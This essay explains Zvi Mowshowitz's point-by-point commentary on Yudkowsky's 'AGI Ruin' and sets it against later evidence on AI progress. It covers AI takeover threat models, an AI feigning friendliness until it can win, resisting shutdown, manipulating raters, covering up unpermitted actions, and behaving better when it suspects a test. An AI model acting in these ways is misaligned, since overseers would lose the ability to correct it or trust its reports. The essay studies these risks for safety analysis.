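# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On A List of Lethalities": His Point-by-Point Commentary on Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin"

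## What was Mowshowitz answering, and what did he conclude?

"On A List of Lethalities" is a long essay of 13 June 2022 in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) point by point and marks where he agrees. *AGI Ruin*, subtitled "A List of Lethalities" and published eight days earlier, gives forty-three numbered reasons for expecting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by default kill everybody on Earth. AGI here means an AI that can do at least the full range of intellectual work that people do.

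Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and by his own count had worked on the problem for twenty-one years. Mowshowitz is a blogger who had previously founded start-ups and spent years playing the card game Magic: The Gathering. He posted his commentary on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, and on his own newsletter under the title *On AGI Ruin*.

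### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky admits at the start of "AGI Ruin" that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill people, and had failed each time. He explains that readers have different ideas about why they would survive, that each wants a different point addressed first, and that some get loudly upset if theirs has to wait. Rather than publish nothing, he published what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants". When a reader objected to the insults in it, he replied that he had spent years being more polite, and that people had nodded along and gone on living their lives.

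Yudkowsky begins with three preliminary points, numbered -3 to -1. In -3 he takes two ideas for granted, which he explains in the edition of the list that MIRI later published. Orthogonality is the idea that a very capable AI could in principle pursue almost any goal, so being intelligent does not make it kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it could turn their atoms into paperclips, and it will do better at its task if it improves itself, gathers resources and keeps its programmers convinced that it is friendly until it is almost sure of winning.

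Mowshowitz's whole response to -3 is that both ideas, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, are true. Much of the argument depends on them, and another reader complained that Yudkowsky assumes in the list that an AGI would try to kill everyone, without arguing for it. The complaint applies to the commentary too. Mowshowitz gives the question one sentence, at #3, where he says that killing people would make the AGI's goals easier to reach, whatever they are. Someone who rejects instrumental convergence will find little in either text to change their mind.

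Point -2 sets a very low standard for success. Alignment usually means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, but Yudkowsky says he will settle for a powerful AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A few lines later he lowers the standard further, saying that alignment has succeeded if there are any survivors at all. He thinks the gap between these standards is small because nearly all the difficulty lies in making an AGI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone. From there, he says, getting the risk under 5% would take only slightly more effort. He gives no argument for this. Mowshowitz adopts the first standard, so when he agrees that alignment is very hard, he means that even meeting that standard is very hard.

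In point -1, Yudkowsky says that none of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He draws a comparison with the function that sets how strongly each artificial neuron in a neural network responds. For decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile. Then they found and popularised a far simpler function that worked better, which keeps the input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Alignment may also have simple, robust answers that people don't have yet.

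After that the list falls into three parts. Section A (#1 to #9) is about why humanity gets one try and not much time. The program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, so human ability is no ceiling (#1). A system far smarter than people, with any channel to the outside world, could build up its own power (#2). This leads to the "first critical try" (#3), which is the first time an AI runs at a level where an alignment failure would kill everyone. People can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from that failure.

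Yudkowsky also argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. The chips that AI runs on (GPUs) are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, so two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well (#4). Building a weak, harmless system would not stop those five (#5). He thinks the first group needs to perform a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an unaligned AGI (#6). His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he says he does not advocate but offers as a mild overestimate of the power required. The MIRI edition changes the term to "pivotal use". He argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform such an act, and that one strong enough to perform it could also kill everybody, so its safety would depend on active design, like that of a nuclear reactor's core (#7 to #9).

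Section B (#10 to #36) is the technical part, on why known methods of alignment would fail. It has four subsections:

- B.1 (#10 to #15) concerns distribution shift, a change between the situations an AI was trained in and those it later meets. Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, and the good behaviour then has to survive the jump to a level where it is dangerous.
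- B.2 (#16 to #24) is about getting a chosen goal into a system at all. Training adjusts a network to score well on a numerical measure of error, the loss function, and Yudkowsky argues that a good score on the outside does not put the matching goal on the inside. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, belongs here too.
- B.3 (#25 to #33) deals with interpretability, research that tries to read what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers, and with whether people could check an AGI's plans and outputs.
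- B.4 (#34 to #36) disposes of some remaining schemes, such as playing several AIs off against each other or keeping one sealed in a "box".

In Section C (#37 to #43), Yudkowsky criticizes his own field. He writes that researchers mostly pick problems they can appear to succeed at, that reading the list will not make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that there is no plan.

Yudkowsky discusses how much time remains once somebody can build a world-destroying AGI, but doesn't say when that will be. Mowshowitz likewise assumes from the start that some group will be able to build one at some unspecified point.

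### The commentary

Mowshowitz begins by warning that he does not work in AI safety, lacks technical knowledge of the field, and expects to be wrong in many ways. He had not meant to write the piece because he feared wasting people's time and making stupid errors. Then anonymous sponsors paid for his time, and he took their willingness to pay as a sign that the piece was worth writing. He does not say how much they paid.

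Mowshowitz puts his conclusions at the top, where he thinks people will actually read them, and his reasoning afterwards. He goes through all the numbered points, quoting from each and replying. Several replies are little more than "Yes, obviously", while others run to many paragraphs in which he thinks aloud, sometimes arguing against himself.

Mowshowitz's agreement on the technical points probably adds little independent confirmation. He has no training in the subject, and he credits Yudkowsky with having taught him over the years, by example, to spot dangers that others miss. His agreement shows that an intelligent outsider who was already sympathetic found the argument sound. His doubts may be more informative, since he had them despite being inclined to agree.

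Mowshowitz also defends the ranting. He would have liked a more logical order, with a map of which points depend on which, but he would keep the rants because, he writes, "The rants contain data." They show Yudkowsky's state of mind and how bad he thinks things are, and a calm version would have misled people about both. Mowshowitz sees the lack of a better document as a sign that civilisation is failing to look at the problem. He does want someone else to write an orderly version without the rants, for occasions that call for one.

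One reader objected that the post's ranting tone is extremely weak evidence of danger. People rant all the time, including when they are wrong, so the tone should raise the estimate of danger only for readers who already agree with Yudkowsky. The objection seems right. The tone is decent evidence of what Yudkowsky believes, but a sceptical reader doesn't already trust his judgement and so can't infer from his beliefs how dangerous the situation is.

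*Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, by a reader who found the original too long and too loosely organised, regroups the points under plain headings: why the problem needs solving, why it is hard, the available techniques, and the state of the field. Mowshowitz thinks a single consistent picture of the situation lies behind all the points, and he makes the more ambitious attempt to reconstruct it in ten claims, labelled M1 to M10.

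| | The claim in plain words | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone, with no second chance. | Agrees, for all practical purposes |
| M2 | The only known pivotal acts need a powerful AGI. Weak systems won't do. | Mostly agrees, but hopes for a path nobody has found yet |
| M3 | Unless a pivotal act stops it, AGI arrives roughly on schedule, safe or not. Within two years of the first group, five more can build one. | Least convinced |
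| M4 | Powerful AGI is so different that safety methods that work on weak AGI fail on it. | Agrees, for all practical purposes |
| M5 | Most safety ideas and most safety work do nothing towards a safe powerful AGI. | Agrees, for all practical purposes |
| M6 | Nobody has a useful plan. Only Yudkowsky seems to understand the problems well enough to explain them, and nobody who can't explain them can do useful work. | Mostly agrees, but thinks there may be valuable others |
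| M7 | Most attempts at safety turn into capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and the whole effort has so far done more harm than good. | Agrees, for all practical purposes |
| M8 | Nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, and any way of looking inside would break down once developers used it in training. | Mostly agrees, but feels unable to judge future progress |
| M9 | People could solve the problem with enough time and survivable failures. They have neither, and an attempt that can't kill you doesn't tell you whether your solution works. | Agrees, for all practical purposes |
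| M10 | Therefore, doom. | Agrees that it follows from M1 to M9 |

M7, one of the five claims Mowshowitz accepts outright, is partly his own. He notes that Yudkowsky never quite says it, but he thinks it follows from the rest and matters a great deal, and he marks his agreement with an exclamation point.

On M1, Mowshowitz gives brief reasons and asserts more than he argues. He tells readers who dislike Yudkowsky's story of an AI building deadly nanotechnology to ignore it, since the argument doesn't depend on that example. He says a sufficiently intelligent system that is on the internet, or can merely talk to people, "simply wins", and the only open question is how intelligent is sufficient. He grants that humanity might get a second chance after a failure, but thinks this very unlikely. At #10 he says he is highly confident that a much smarter AGI could get people to do what it wants through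 text alone, but that explaining why would be unwise.

### How the ten claims add up to doom

Mowshowitz accepts that M10 follows if the other nine hold. M1 and M9 together mean that alignment has to work the first time. M3 adds a deadline, and M2 means that the only known way to remove it is to use a powerful AGI, which is itself the danger. M4, M5 and M8 rule out the methods people might hope to use on that AGI. M6 and M7 leave no hope that the existing field will find better methods in time.

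A weak link therefore matters, and M3 matters most. Mowshowitz thinks the problem might be solvable if humanity had only one try but no short deadline, and that the two constraints together make it nearly impossible. He finds the short deadline plausible but is not at all confident in it. Without it, the situation would be much less hopeless, though still dangerous. Yudkowsky says in #4 that either constraint alone (one try with unlimited time, or unlimited tries within a time limit) would threaten humanity by historical standards.

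Mowshowitz puts no numbers on his verdicts, but a made-up example shows how they combine. Suppose someone treats the five claims he accepts as certain, gives M2, M6 and M8 an 80% chance each, gives M3 50%, and treats them all as independent. The probability that all nine claims hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 26%, and doom is at least that likely. The claims actually depend on one another, which would probably raise the figure. This illustrates the simpler of his two grounds for alarm, which is that the bad scenario has a real chance of being true and that alone makes the situation unacceptable.

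His other, stronger ground is that the probability of doom would be unacceptably high even if all his optimistic doubts turned out to be right. For that he has to rely on the claims he does not doubt. Aligned AI would still be harder to build than unaligned AI, probably much harder, and would need extra work and time, if anyone can manage it at all. The first serious failure would still be the last, and people who believe they have more time would still not know how much. He adds that his doubts mostly don't change what needs to be done or give anyone an idea of how to do it.

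## Does he accept that time is short and that nobody has a workable plan?

Mowshowitz agrees that nobody has a plan, but he is much less sure that time is short. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over #4, the claim that five other groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. His reply begins, "This is NOT obvious to me."

### The two-year deadline

In #4, Yudkowsky argues that over time, actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He adds that some large developers show no sign of holding back, such as Facebook's AI research group, whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

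Mowshowitz thinks this assumes a lot. Either AGI needs no more deep insights, or several groups will find each insight one after another, or each insight will leak quickly in a form others can use. It also assumes that the sixth-best group is never far behind the best, which rules out lasting differences in skill, resources, a team's internal know-how, or willingness to try an approach at sufficient scale.

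Mowshowitz grants that groups often finish close together. Several had just built systems that make pictures from a text prompt, and start-ups and scientists race each other all the time. He thinks this happens especially with incremental improvements, where the timing depends on who decides to spend money on a problem this year. He also gives counterexamples, in which anybody could have worked something out for years but nobody did, people kept doing something badly for a very long time, or someone told everyone about a discovery and everyone ignored it.

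He names no examples of these, which makes them hard to weigh. Yudkowsky's preamble does contain one, the simple function for artificial neurons that the field took decades to find and popularise. It supports half of Mowshowitz's doubt, since it suggests that important ideas may well be waiting for someone to notice them. But this one spread to everybody once people saw that it worked, so it gives no reason to think a discoverer could keep the next one secret.

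Mowshowitz also gathers from Yudkowsky's other writing that #4 partly depends on someone stealing the leader's code and removing whatever makes it safe. He agrees that developers will need serious security, which may be unrealistic at scale. But the thieves would have to know what to steal and how to use it, and he says he is "done assuming such competencies will exist at all".

One reader replied that the thief to worry about is China, not Facebook. To keep a determined state out, a developer would have to keep its computers off the internet permanently. Staff could never connect them to update software, cleaners could never go near them, and the developer would somehow have to find guards it could trust. Even that might work for only a few years. This is a good answer to the point about competence, since a state can hire people who know what to take. But it doesn't support the numbers in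 #4, because a few years is longer than two and theft by one state would add only one actor rather than five.

### What changes if the deadline is wrong

Yudkowsky objects to weak, safe systems on the grounds that somebody else destroys the world six months later. If the leading group had a ten-year lead, this objection would be much weaker during those ten years. The group could stay with weak systems, study them and put off any pivotal act. If it caught a system planning harm, it could refuse to run that system without leaving the outcome to a more reckless rival.

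A group with extra years would still get only one first critical try. Mowshowitz also accepts M4, that safety methods for weak AI fail on powerful AI. So in his view the extra years would help only if people used them to understand the problem, and a long record of well-behaved weak systems would be little evidence that a powerful one is safe. He also expects any group to face internal pressure not to wait and a continuing risk that it has misjudged its rivals.

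Another reader suggested that M3 could fail for political reasons. An AI might cause a disaster without being strong enough to win outright, and the disaster might convince all the relevant developers that the danger is real. Humanity has done reasonably well at avoiding things that would obviously destroy it at once, such as nuclear war. The reader conceded that somebody would eventually think they knew how to build AGI safely, and that there would still be only one chance.

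### How far behind are the rivals?

Yudkowsky offered no measurements to support his two-year estimate. Since then Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built an index that combines many standard tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, at least five other developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba) had passed that level by 20 April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5's release. Alibaba passed it by a fraction of a point, well within the margin of error. Meta, formerly Facebook, is the company Yudkowsky repeatedly used as his example of the one that ends the world. Its Muse Spark model came out about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had first reached that model's score.

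The leaders are also close to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than fourteen.

Open-weight models matter especially here, because their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone can download and run them without stealing anything. Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

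The followers have managed this with far fewer chips. "GPUs are everywhere" is only loosely true. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, later built GLM-5.3, which Mantell and Stewart place only six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity. In a controlled test, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, so the abilities that spread include dangerous ones. Mowshowitz had thought that a gap in resources might give a leader a lasting advantage, but so far even a very large gap has produced a lead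 of months.

This evidence makes #4 more plausible but doesn't test it. Yudkowsky's two years begin when the leader can destroy the world, and these scores come from models that can't. The scores also show mostly steady improvement, and Mowshowitz already expected groups to finish close together under those conditions. His doubt was about a hard step that nobody had yet taken, and small gaps before such a step are weak evidence of the gap after it. Followers can also learn from a leader's public model, for instance by training their own on its answers, but they couldn't do so if the leader kept a dangerous model to itself.

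The real gaps are probably somewhat larger than the measured ones. Both Epoch AI and Raschka caution that labs may have stronger models in private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag of open-weight models at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't practise on. All these gaps are still well under two years. The evidence has gone against Mowshowitz on lasting differences in competence and resources, but since 2022 it has neither strengthened nor weakened his point about a secret insight.

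### Does stopping the others need a dangerous AI?

If rivals are only months behind, the leader has to stop them soon, which is why Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act. Mowshowitz accepts that somebody must perform one, a premise that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects. He is unsure about M2, and about whether every feasible pivotal act needs a powerful and therefore dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky does argue for this in #7. He says that if people could perform a pivotal act unaided, they could do it now. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. So they need an AI that can work out things they couldn't, and an AI like that isn't weak.

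In point #11, Yudkowsky says that developers can give an AI millions of cheap, safe training runs at an easy task, but can't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to succeed at something far from anything it had practised. In #30 he says that checking the AI's plan beforehand wouldn't solve this. If the plan works because the AI knows things about the world that people don't, then people can't trace everything the plan will do.

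Mowshowitz points out that human thinking isn't safe either. People might devise and carry out a pivotal act with no AGI at all or, he suggests at #9, supply all the dangerous thinking in a joint effort with an AI. At #30 he notes that people could check some outputs that they could never have produced, such as many mathematical proofs. He finds it highly plausible that no combination of such outputs would be enough to stop other AGIs, but he isn't convinced.

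Mowshowitz offers no plan of his own. He says he wouldn't write about an idea he thought would work, so the lack of public ideas is weak evidence that none exist. He adds that many failed searches may provide little more evidence than one if the searchers share the same blind spots.

Invented numbers can illustrate the strength of the first argument. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an easier pivotal act exists, and a 50% chance that someone would have found it by now if it did. If finders always published, public silence should lower the 30% to about 18%. If only one finder in five would publish, silence lowers it to about 28%. So Mowshowitz is right that silence means little when finders keep quiet. Yudkowsky gives some reason to think they do, since he writes in #6 that the public would not accept any of the pivotal acts he knows of.

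But silence never raises the estimate above 30%, so the argument can justify keeping a hope someone already has but gives no new reason for it. It also doesn't answer #7, where Yudkowsky's argument is about how much power the job takes, which doesn't depend on who has spoken up. And a secret plan gets no outside criticism, which is a serious drawback if most ideas in the field are as bad as Mowshowitz believes. One reader proposed a compromise in which people would submit ideas privately to trusted experts, who would publish the harmless ones and pass the promising ones to people with resources.

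Another reader did publicly propose a candidate plan. A language model, sealed off from the world, would write a textbook on alignment with roughly the ability of ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for twenty years. Experts would check it, and could reset the model and compare several versions. The reader was betting that an AI would surpass people at mathematics long before it surpassed them at deception, because humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics.

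Others doubted this because people fall for crude manipulation every day, and an AI that can solve alignment has to understand agents and deception, which are what the problem is about. The doubters seem to have the better case, but they showed only that the range between useful and dangerous may be narrow. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the range is empty.

### No plan, and who might write one

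In #42, Yudkowsky says that worlds that survive have a written, public plan decades in advance, and that he can immediately point out gaping holes in every candidate plan this world has. Mowshowitz agrees about this world. He had asked people what someone directing policy for the US President could do, and they suggested essentially nothing useful beyond hiring chip designers away to design solar panels.

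Mowshowitz doesn't accept that surviving worlds must have a workable plan. He argues that almost nobody in any field has a plan Yudkowsky couldn't pick apart, and that people normally muddle through by trial and error. He concedes that this won't work when the first failure kills everyone, so the argument offers little comfort. It is still a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's standard, because if humans never write plans that good, a survival strategy that depends on one may not be possible.

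Yudkowsky takes it as another bad sign that after twenty-one years he still had to write the list himself (#41). He grants that others may have understood the problem and been unable to write it up, but he isn't hopeful. Mowshowitz takes that possibility much more seriously. He thinks that at most a handful of people in AI safety have written enough to have the necessary skill, and that anybody else who ranted with that much contempt would expect a bad reception. Even Yudkowsky took years to do it. This argument about why others have been silent is better than the one about pivotal acts, because anybody can see the obstacles. It is a good reason to agree mostly, but not fully, with M6.

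In #37 Yudkowsky says that young people usually take on a hard problem with optimism, fail repeatedly and end up as cynical old veterans. For example, the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped to make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Yudkowsky wants newcomers to AGI to become cynical immediately, because he thinks nobody would survive the first big failure to become a veteran.

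Mowshowitz replies that cynical old veterans mostly don't solve problems. They have run out of ideas, and they explain to newcomers why new ideas won't work, sometimes wrongly. He adds that many problems turn out to be easy once someone really tries, and that start-up founders often succeed partly because they don't know what they are taking on. He wants newcomers to believe that alignment is extremely hard and stay enthusiastic anyway.

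His own experience somewhat weakens his argument. He says that as a Magic: The Gathering veteran he was better at getting things right the first time but worse at real innovation. He leaves open which matters more here, but getting things right the first time seems more important on a problem with one critical try. He still ends up close to Yudkowsky, hoping for newcomers who know exactly why the problem looks impossible and calling everyone else "far worse than worthless".

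Mowshowitz is more optimistic about training. Yudkowsky says in #39 that he doesn't know how to teach people to notice lethal problems unprompted. Mowshowitz thinks this skill is close to security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be attacked, and that few people have seriously tried to teach it. One reader reported learning it during an internship but acknowledged that the programme had probably selected people likely to pick it up.

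In #40 Yudkowsky says that nobody can pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He has slightly more hope for large rewards paid after the work is done. Mowshowitz answers that such rewards don't motivate people much when even good work will probably fail and earn nothing.

He sees a different advantage in spending the $5 million on one genius. A funder could choose someone who understands how hard the problem is and who would at least be likely to fail without making things worse. Spending the same sum on twenty-five people at $200,000 each might do more harm than spending nothing. But a genius who starts thinking about AGI might discover how to build it. Mowshowitz calls this the real crux and says he doesn't know which side is right.

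### Has safety work done more harm than good?

That fear of helping the wrong side is also behind M7, a point Mowshowitz adds to Yudkowsky's case. He thinks most funding for AI safety has in practice paid for capabilities research. People who can't recognise the hard parts of alignment work on something easier, which often makes AI more powerful, or convince themselves that they have solved the problem and so are willing to switch on an AGI. He concludes that growing the field is quite likely a bad idea unless the new people understand what they face or try to slow AGI down.

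M7 is the claim Mowshowitz agrees with most emphatically, but it is one of the least supported, and he gives very little evidence for it. He says the total effect of safety work is probably negative even without certain large and obviously harmful projects, but he doesn't name them or show how he adds up the rest. When a reader asked at what point safety work had become harmful, one reply was that this became visible with OpenAI in 2015 and had arguably happened earlier, with DeepMind. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether those companies count as safety efforts.

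One reader objected that the people most worth recruiting already do capabilities research or plan to. If they do useless alignment work instead, AI advances more slowly, and the few researchers doing real work have more time to succeed. M7 would refute this argument only if useless alignment work advanced capabilities faster than deliberate attempts to advance them, which seems unlikely.

Another reader answered that weak work harms newcomers. If it makes up most of the field, new people see it first and learn to imitate it, including some who would otherwise have done something valuable. The objector replied that recruiting many more people could still produce more good researchers in total. But that assumes later recruits are as promising as earlier ones, and wide recruiting probably brings in less promising people.

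Whether recruiting someone helps depends largely on what they would otherwise have done. Moving someone out of capabilities research probably helps even if their alignment work is poor, while Mowshowitz's worry applies to a student who would otherwise have entered an unrelated field. A third reader had found that most ordinary people who learn of the danger don't attempt alignment research. They offer practical help, tell their friends, or try to slow the companies down, and Mowshowitz's conclusion already allows for the last of these. Where safety-minded people should work was still in dispute in October 2026, when deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* urged them to quit the leading labs.

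## Does he accept that known alignment methods would fail?

Mowshowitz mostly accepts that known alignment methods would fail. He agrees with the general argument of Section B, the technical part of the list, which is why he thinks most safety work is useless. He still argues with about ten of the section's twenty-seven points, and later evidence supports him on some of them.

### The argument he accepts

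Yudkowsky points out in #10 that developers have to train an AI while it is still weak, because they wouldn't survive a dangerous AI's failures and so couldn't learn from them. He doesn't expect the good behaviour learned in training to carry over, because becoming more intelligent changes the AI's situation. A smarter system has options that the weaker one lacked, and problems that a patch had suppressed may come back (#12). If its abilities grow quickly, many of these failures could appear at about the same time (#15).

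He also argues that training on a goal doesn't install that goal (#16), using human evolution as his example. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who pursue other desires instead. Those desires usually led to descendants, but people later invented contraception. Farming began some 40,000 years into what Yudkowsky treats as a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even after that, people's desires still tended to spread their genes. That changed only with a burst of technology near the end, so somebody watching for the first 40,000 years would have seen nothing wrong.

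Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks people give the example of evolution too little respect. But he says the argument doesn't need it, because many things are true of a system only while it is weak, and developers will rely on some of them without realising it. This argument seems safer, since evolution is a single case and nobody supervised it or corrected its mistakes. Yudkowsky anticipates such objections and advises suspicion of people who dismiss the one known case without naming equally deadly dangers of their own. That is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that evolution and AI training are alike.

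Mowshowitz answers #16 by saying that if training on a score won't install the goal, people need to do something else, though he doesn't know what. He also doesn't think success with weak systems would settle the matter, since he holds in M9 that an attempt that can't kill you isn't a real test. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, remained low. This is consistent with M9, and with M4, which is about what happens when something far stronger replaces that model.

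### Will the worst problems show up early?

In #13, Yudkowsky says that many of a superintelligence's alignment problems won't appear in systems weak enough to be safe. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the others will appear later. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, provoke them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on a superintelligence.

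Mowshowitz accepts the general claim but thinks deception is a poor example. He cites humans, dogs and cats to show that deceiving others takes no special intelligence, so he expects that people could easily make it appear in a safe system. He is more afraid of problems that neither weak AIs nor humans have, because nobody will think of them. He argues that people can't prepare for those one at a time, so they need a general solution or have to hope that no such problems exist.

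One reader suggested an example, an AI that reasons about the wider cosmos and so becomes vulnerable to threats from agents it has no contact with. But since a reader thought of this problem, it is no longer one that nobody can think of.

Mowshowitz was right about deception. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

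*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick experiment on whether Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. It took a tempting shortcut in its task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

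OpenAI's findings are less alarming. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models did better or worse when told what the test was for, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may fit the Fable result, because the added line mentioned both a test and what it measured.

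Nobody has a good measure of the overall effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

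So this deception-like behaviour has arrived while people can still study it, as Mowshowitz expected. This is only partly good news, since by Yudkowsky's admittedly rough guess about half of the problems would still be to come. The models in these studies also behaved differently in ways that people could detect, so we can't infer from the results how often a much better deceiver would get caught. Mowshowitz answers "Yes, obviously" to Yudkowsky's #31, that you can't learn from an AI's behaviour what it wants to hide.

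Fixes for problems seen early may also fail later. In #14 Yudkowsky considers an AI that sees a real chance to overpower its programmers. He expects that if developers trained a weak system out of a toy version of this behaviour, the patch would break in a superintelligence. Mowshowitz replies that people take control of their own rewards all the time, so this behaviour is coming in AI too. He thinks a fix has almost no chance if the developers only want to make the current system stop, but may have some chance if they are trying to understand what is going on.

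### Would an AI that flatters people be safe enough?

Mowshowitz agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI trained on people's ratings of its answers can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters (#18). More generally, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to aim an AI at things in the world instead of at its own inputs (#19). For example, if an AI's goal is for a webcam to show the right picture, some ways of achieving this would kill everyone outside the picture.

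Mowshowitz has a feeling that somebody could overcome this problem, but gives no argument. He could have cited Yudkowsky's concession that humans ended up caring at least partly about the world around them, which means such caring can arise even if nobody knows how to produce it.

Their disagreement about #20 is sharper. Human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that predicts their ratings well has to learn those errors too. Yudkowsky says perfectly maximising the ratings kills the raters. Mowshowitz thinks this is a leap. An AI that puts chips in people's heads to control them would be deadly, but he thinks #20 describes one that tells people what they want to hear, even when the results will be bad. He points out that politicians do this too, and people usually survive it. He believes that he or Yudkowsky could, more likely than not, use such an AI to carry out a pivotal act without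 killing a billion people. He assumes that the AI is only trying to get a good rating for each separate answer and isn't scheming to get better ratings later.

One reader replied that people survive politicians because politicians are fairly predictable and slow enough to give others time to respond, and because democracy and transparency keep them in check. The reader added that politicians still kill a lot of people despite these limits.

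This is a fair reply, but Mowshowitz's own views raise a stronger objection. He believes a much smarter AGI could talk people into anything. If so, one that wants a high rating for a single answer could use that answer to manipulate its rater. His assumption rules out long schemes but not manipulation within one answer, and he doesn't explain why the AI would stop at flattery. His argument works better for an AI only modestly smarter than its raters, but it is unclear whether such an AI could carry out a pivotal act.

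### Does evolution show that there is no simple solution?

In #21, which Yudkowsky calls the central result, he argues that once an AI's abilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than its alignment. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that merely matches the intended one in all the training cases, because that goal causes no errors there. This is how humans could get to the Moon while no longer pursuing what evolution had selected them for.

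Mowshowitz finds this explanation unintuitive and isn't sure he has understood it, but he accepts the conclusion. He notes that training doesn't catch every false belief either, only those that cause errors affecting the score. In his version, training for ability is more likely to find something general, while training for alignment is likely to permanently lock in a stand-in for the real goal. One reader claimed the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Lindsey writes that alignment training in present models "often generalizes poorly", which gives Yudkowsky some support, though these models' abilities haven't yet made the leap that #21 is about.

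In #22 Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why natural selection could find it, and that alignment has no such core. Mowshowitz replies that natural selection didn't find a simple core of alignment, but that for most of its history finding one would have brought no advantage. An animal that can't work out how its actions affect its number of descendants gains nothing from wanting descendants in the abstract. Fixing that goal in place might even have hurt the animal by making it less flexible. The goal could have helped only once people were clever enough to act on it, perhaps as late as industrial civilisation, which left very little time for selection to work.

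This weakens the inference from evolution. If there was almost no pressure to find a simple core of alignment, the failure to find one is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. But Mowshowitz gives no argument that it does exist. He says that it may not exist even in theory and that nobody should plan on finding it. He is also unconvinced that general intelligence has a simple core. If it doesn't, a sudden leap in ability is less likely.

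### Could an AI accept being switched off?

Corrigibility is hard because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. Yudkowsky puts it as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead" (#23). MIRI tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get them to do so. Yudkowsky compares the task in #24 to teaching a system arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but it would probably break on new ones.

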